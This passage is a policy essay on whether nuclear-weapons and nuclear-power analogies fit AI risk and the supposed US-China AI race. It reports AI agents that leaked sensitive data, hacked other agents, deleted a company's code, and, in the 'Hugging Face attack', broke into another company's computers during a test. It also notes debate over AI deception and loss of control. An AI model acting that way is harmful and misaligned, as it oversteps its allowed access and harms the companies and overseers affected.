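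Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does terrible harm that its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was speculative in the same sense, and it turned out to be zero, but the physicists did the calculation before they tested the bomb. If the danger from AI is similar, that is a reason to do the research first, but AI companies are building more powerful systems while the question is still open.

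### No AI Hiroshima

The destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, ended any doubt about whether an atomic bomb would work and what it would do to a city. Governments argued afterward about who should control such bombs, not whether they were dangerous. Tests also gave conclusive evidence that a bomb worked, as the Americans found when they detected the Soviet test in 1949.

AI has no equivalent moment. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. One expert can see a system as AGI while another sees it as a clever tool, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and whether anyone has reached AGI.

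The dangers of AI are also appearing gradually. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI agents that leaked sensitive information, hacked other agents and deleted a company's code. It cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee all the ways small failures combine. Jackson expects many AI accidents, each well short of a national catastrophe, whose combined harm will grow and perhaps exceed the benefits.

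If he is right, being first matters less than it did with the bomb. A country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could gain more in the long run. His argument depends on the worst accidents being survivable, and he limits it to futures between abundance and extinction.

Gradual harm gives people time to learn, as regulators learned from air crashes. It also lets them get used to the danger. Rendall and colleagues think this has happened with nuclear weapons, and that because deterrence has not failed yet, governments behave as if it never will.

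The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a demonstration so far. It helped prompt the employees' letter on pacing, and OpenAI temporarily halted some of its training. But people could draw opposite conclusions from it. Those who fear a loss of control could point to hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered. Others could reply that the test environment was badly secured, that investigators reconstructed the attack within weeks, and that the damage was limited.

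Hiroshima was only a partial warning, though. Most people learned about fallout only after the Castle Bravo test, and scientists did not warn until the 1980s that smoke from burning cities might cool the planet. The bombing also prompted Stalin to order a crash program that same month to build a Soviet bomb. An AI disaster might lead to controls, but it might also convince governments that they need the system that caused it.

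### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI aside and argue that the risk of AI accidents is better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms its own people, so it gains little from being more reckless than its neighbors. They think unsafe AI would likewise do most of its damage at home. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power, and public opposition in many countries severely limited its growth.

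Races between companies are more common, because a company can leave others to bear the cost of its accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, where companies competed by cutting corners until regulation made them pay for safety.

This account fits an AI system that misreads medical scans or denies loans unfairly well, but it fits the July attack less well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and similar agents could as easily break into computers abroad. Reactor accidents do not always stay local either, since fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986.

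The attack also raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment. They expect a system to have to perform well in unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so that a dangerous system would fail early and its developers would fix it. OpenAI's agents did fail early, but they did real damage during the test meant to reveal such failures. People noticed and OpenAI changed its methods, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Rendall and colleagues disagree with them about whether finding and fixing failures this way will keep working as systems become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could correct a system much more intelligent than themselves.

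In 2026 the two critics extended their case against nuclear models in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was possible only because bombs need material that is hard to make. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict more and more research, and one cheaper training method could still make those restrictions fail. The critics would rather help society withstand attacks, for example by finding weaknesses in hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

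Critics of controls on the most powerful AI systems understate the physical bottleneck that advanced chips create, but they are right that such controls do little about abilities that have already spread. Their alternative, preparing society to withstand misuse, works best against hackers and criminals, whose attacks a prepared society can survive. It offers less protection against a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

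*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an internet forum, suggests that the essay it answers is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. People may also like nuclear analogies because they make their own work seem momentous.

In *AI Is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews 55 analogies for AI. He finds that metaphors influence policy at several stages, from how engineers develop a technology to how judges rule on it. Calling AI a weapon suggests that the defense ministry should handle it in secret, while comparing it to nuclear power suggests licenses and public inspectors. Maas accepts the use of analogies but wants people to notice what each one assumes. His warning is strongest for short labels such as "arms race" and "Manhattan Project", which can suggest a policy before anyone has compared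 the cases.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has become the best-known critic of such claims. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it. The real race to AGI, in this view, is between companies that are mostly American. The headline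 of Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* makes the same point.

A Transformer article, which draws on a paper its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of companies using the story of a race with China. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on President Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for a national AGI project.

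Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that calling the competition an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the race gives AI companies a claim on government support. The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was just as useful to the Air Force, which believed in it.

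The more serious charge is that race talk will cause the race it describes. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that people in China hear American warnings too. If leaders in Beijing come to believe that the loser will be permanently behind, they may start the crash program the Americans fear. Race talk can also weaken people in China who want restraint. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House had published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures.

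One reply from defenders of the race is that the Americans did not invent the competition. By Transformer's own account, American alarm began in 2017, after the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. But being a leader in a useful industry is a different goal from reaching superintelligence first, so the plan is better evidence of a rivalry than of a race to a decisive weapon.

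Another reply is that being wrong would be too dangerous. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The same reasoning kept the Manhattan Project going in 1944, and it is just as hard to refute now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more careful defense. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down for safety at the most dangerous point without being overtaken, while a country level with its rival could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leading country chooses to slow down, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. Their first objection concerns one government and could lapse after an election, but the second applies to any American lead large enough to be useful.

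The critics hold both that China is not racing and that American talk of a race will make it do so, but such talk had been common for nine years by 2026. If China was still not racing, the effect must be weak or slow. There are small signs of movement toward racing. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 did not mention AGI, while the five-year plan of March 2026 said the country would "explore development paths" toward it. Transformer describes this wording as cautious and noncommittal. American export controls have probably influenced Chinese policy more than speeches have. The talk seems to have had a clearer effect in the United States, where companies and officials have repeatedly used it to oppose regulation.
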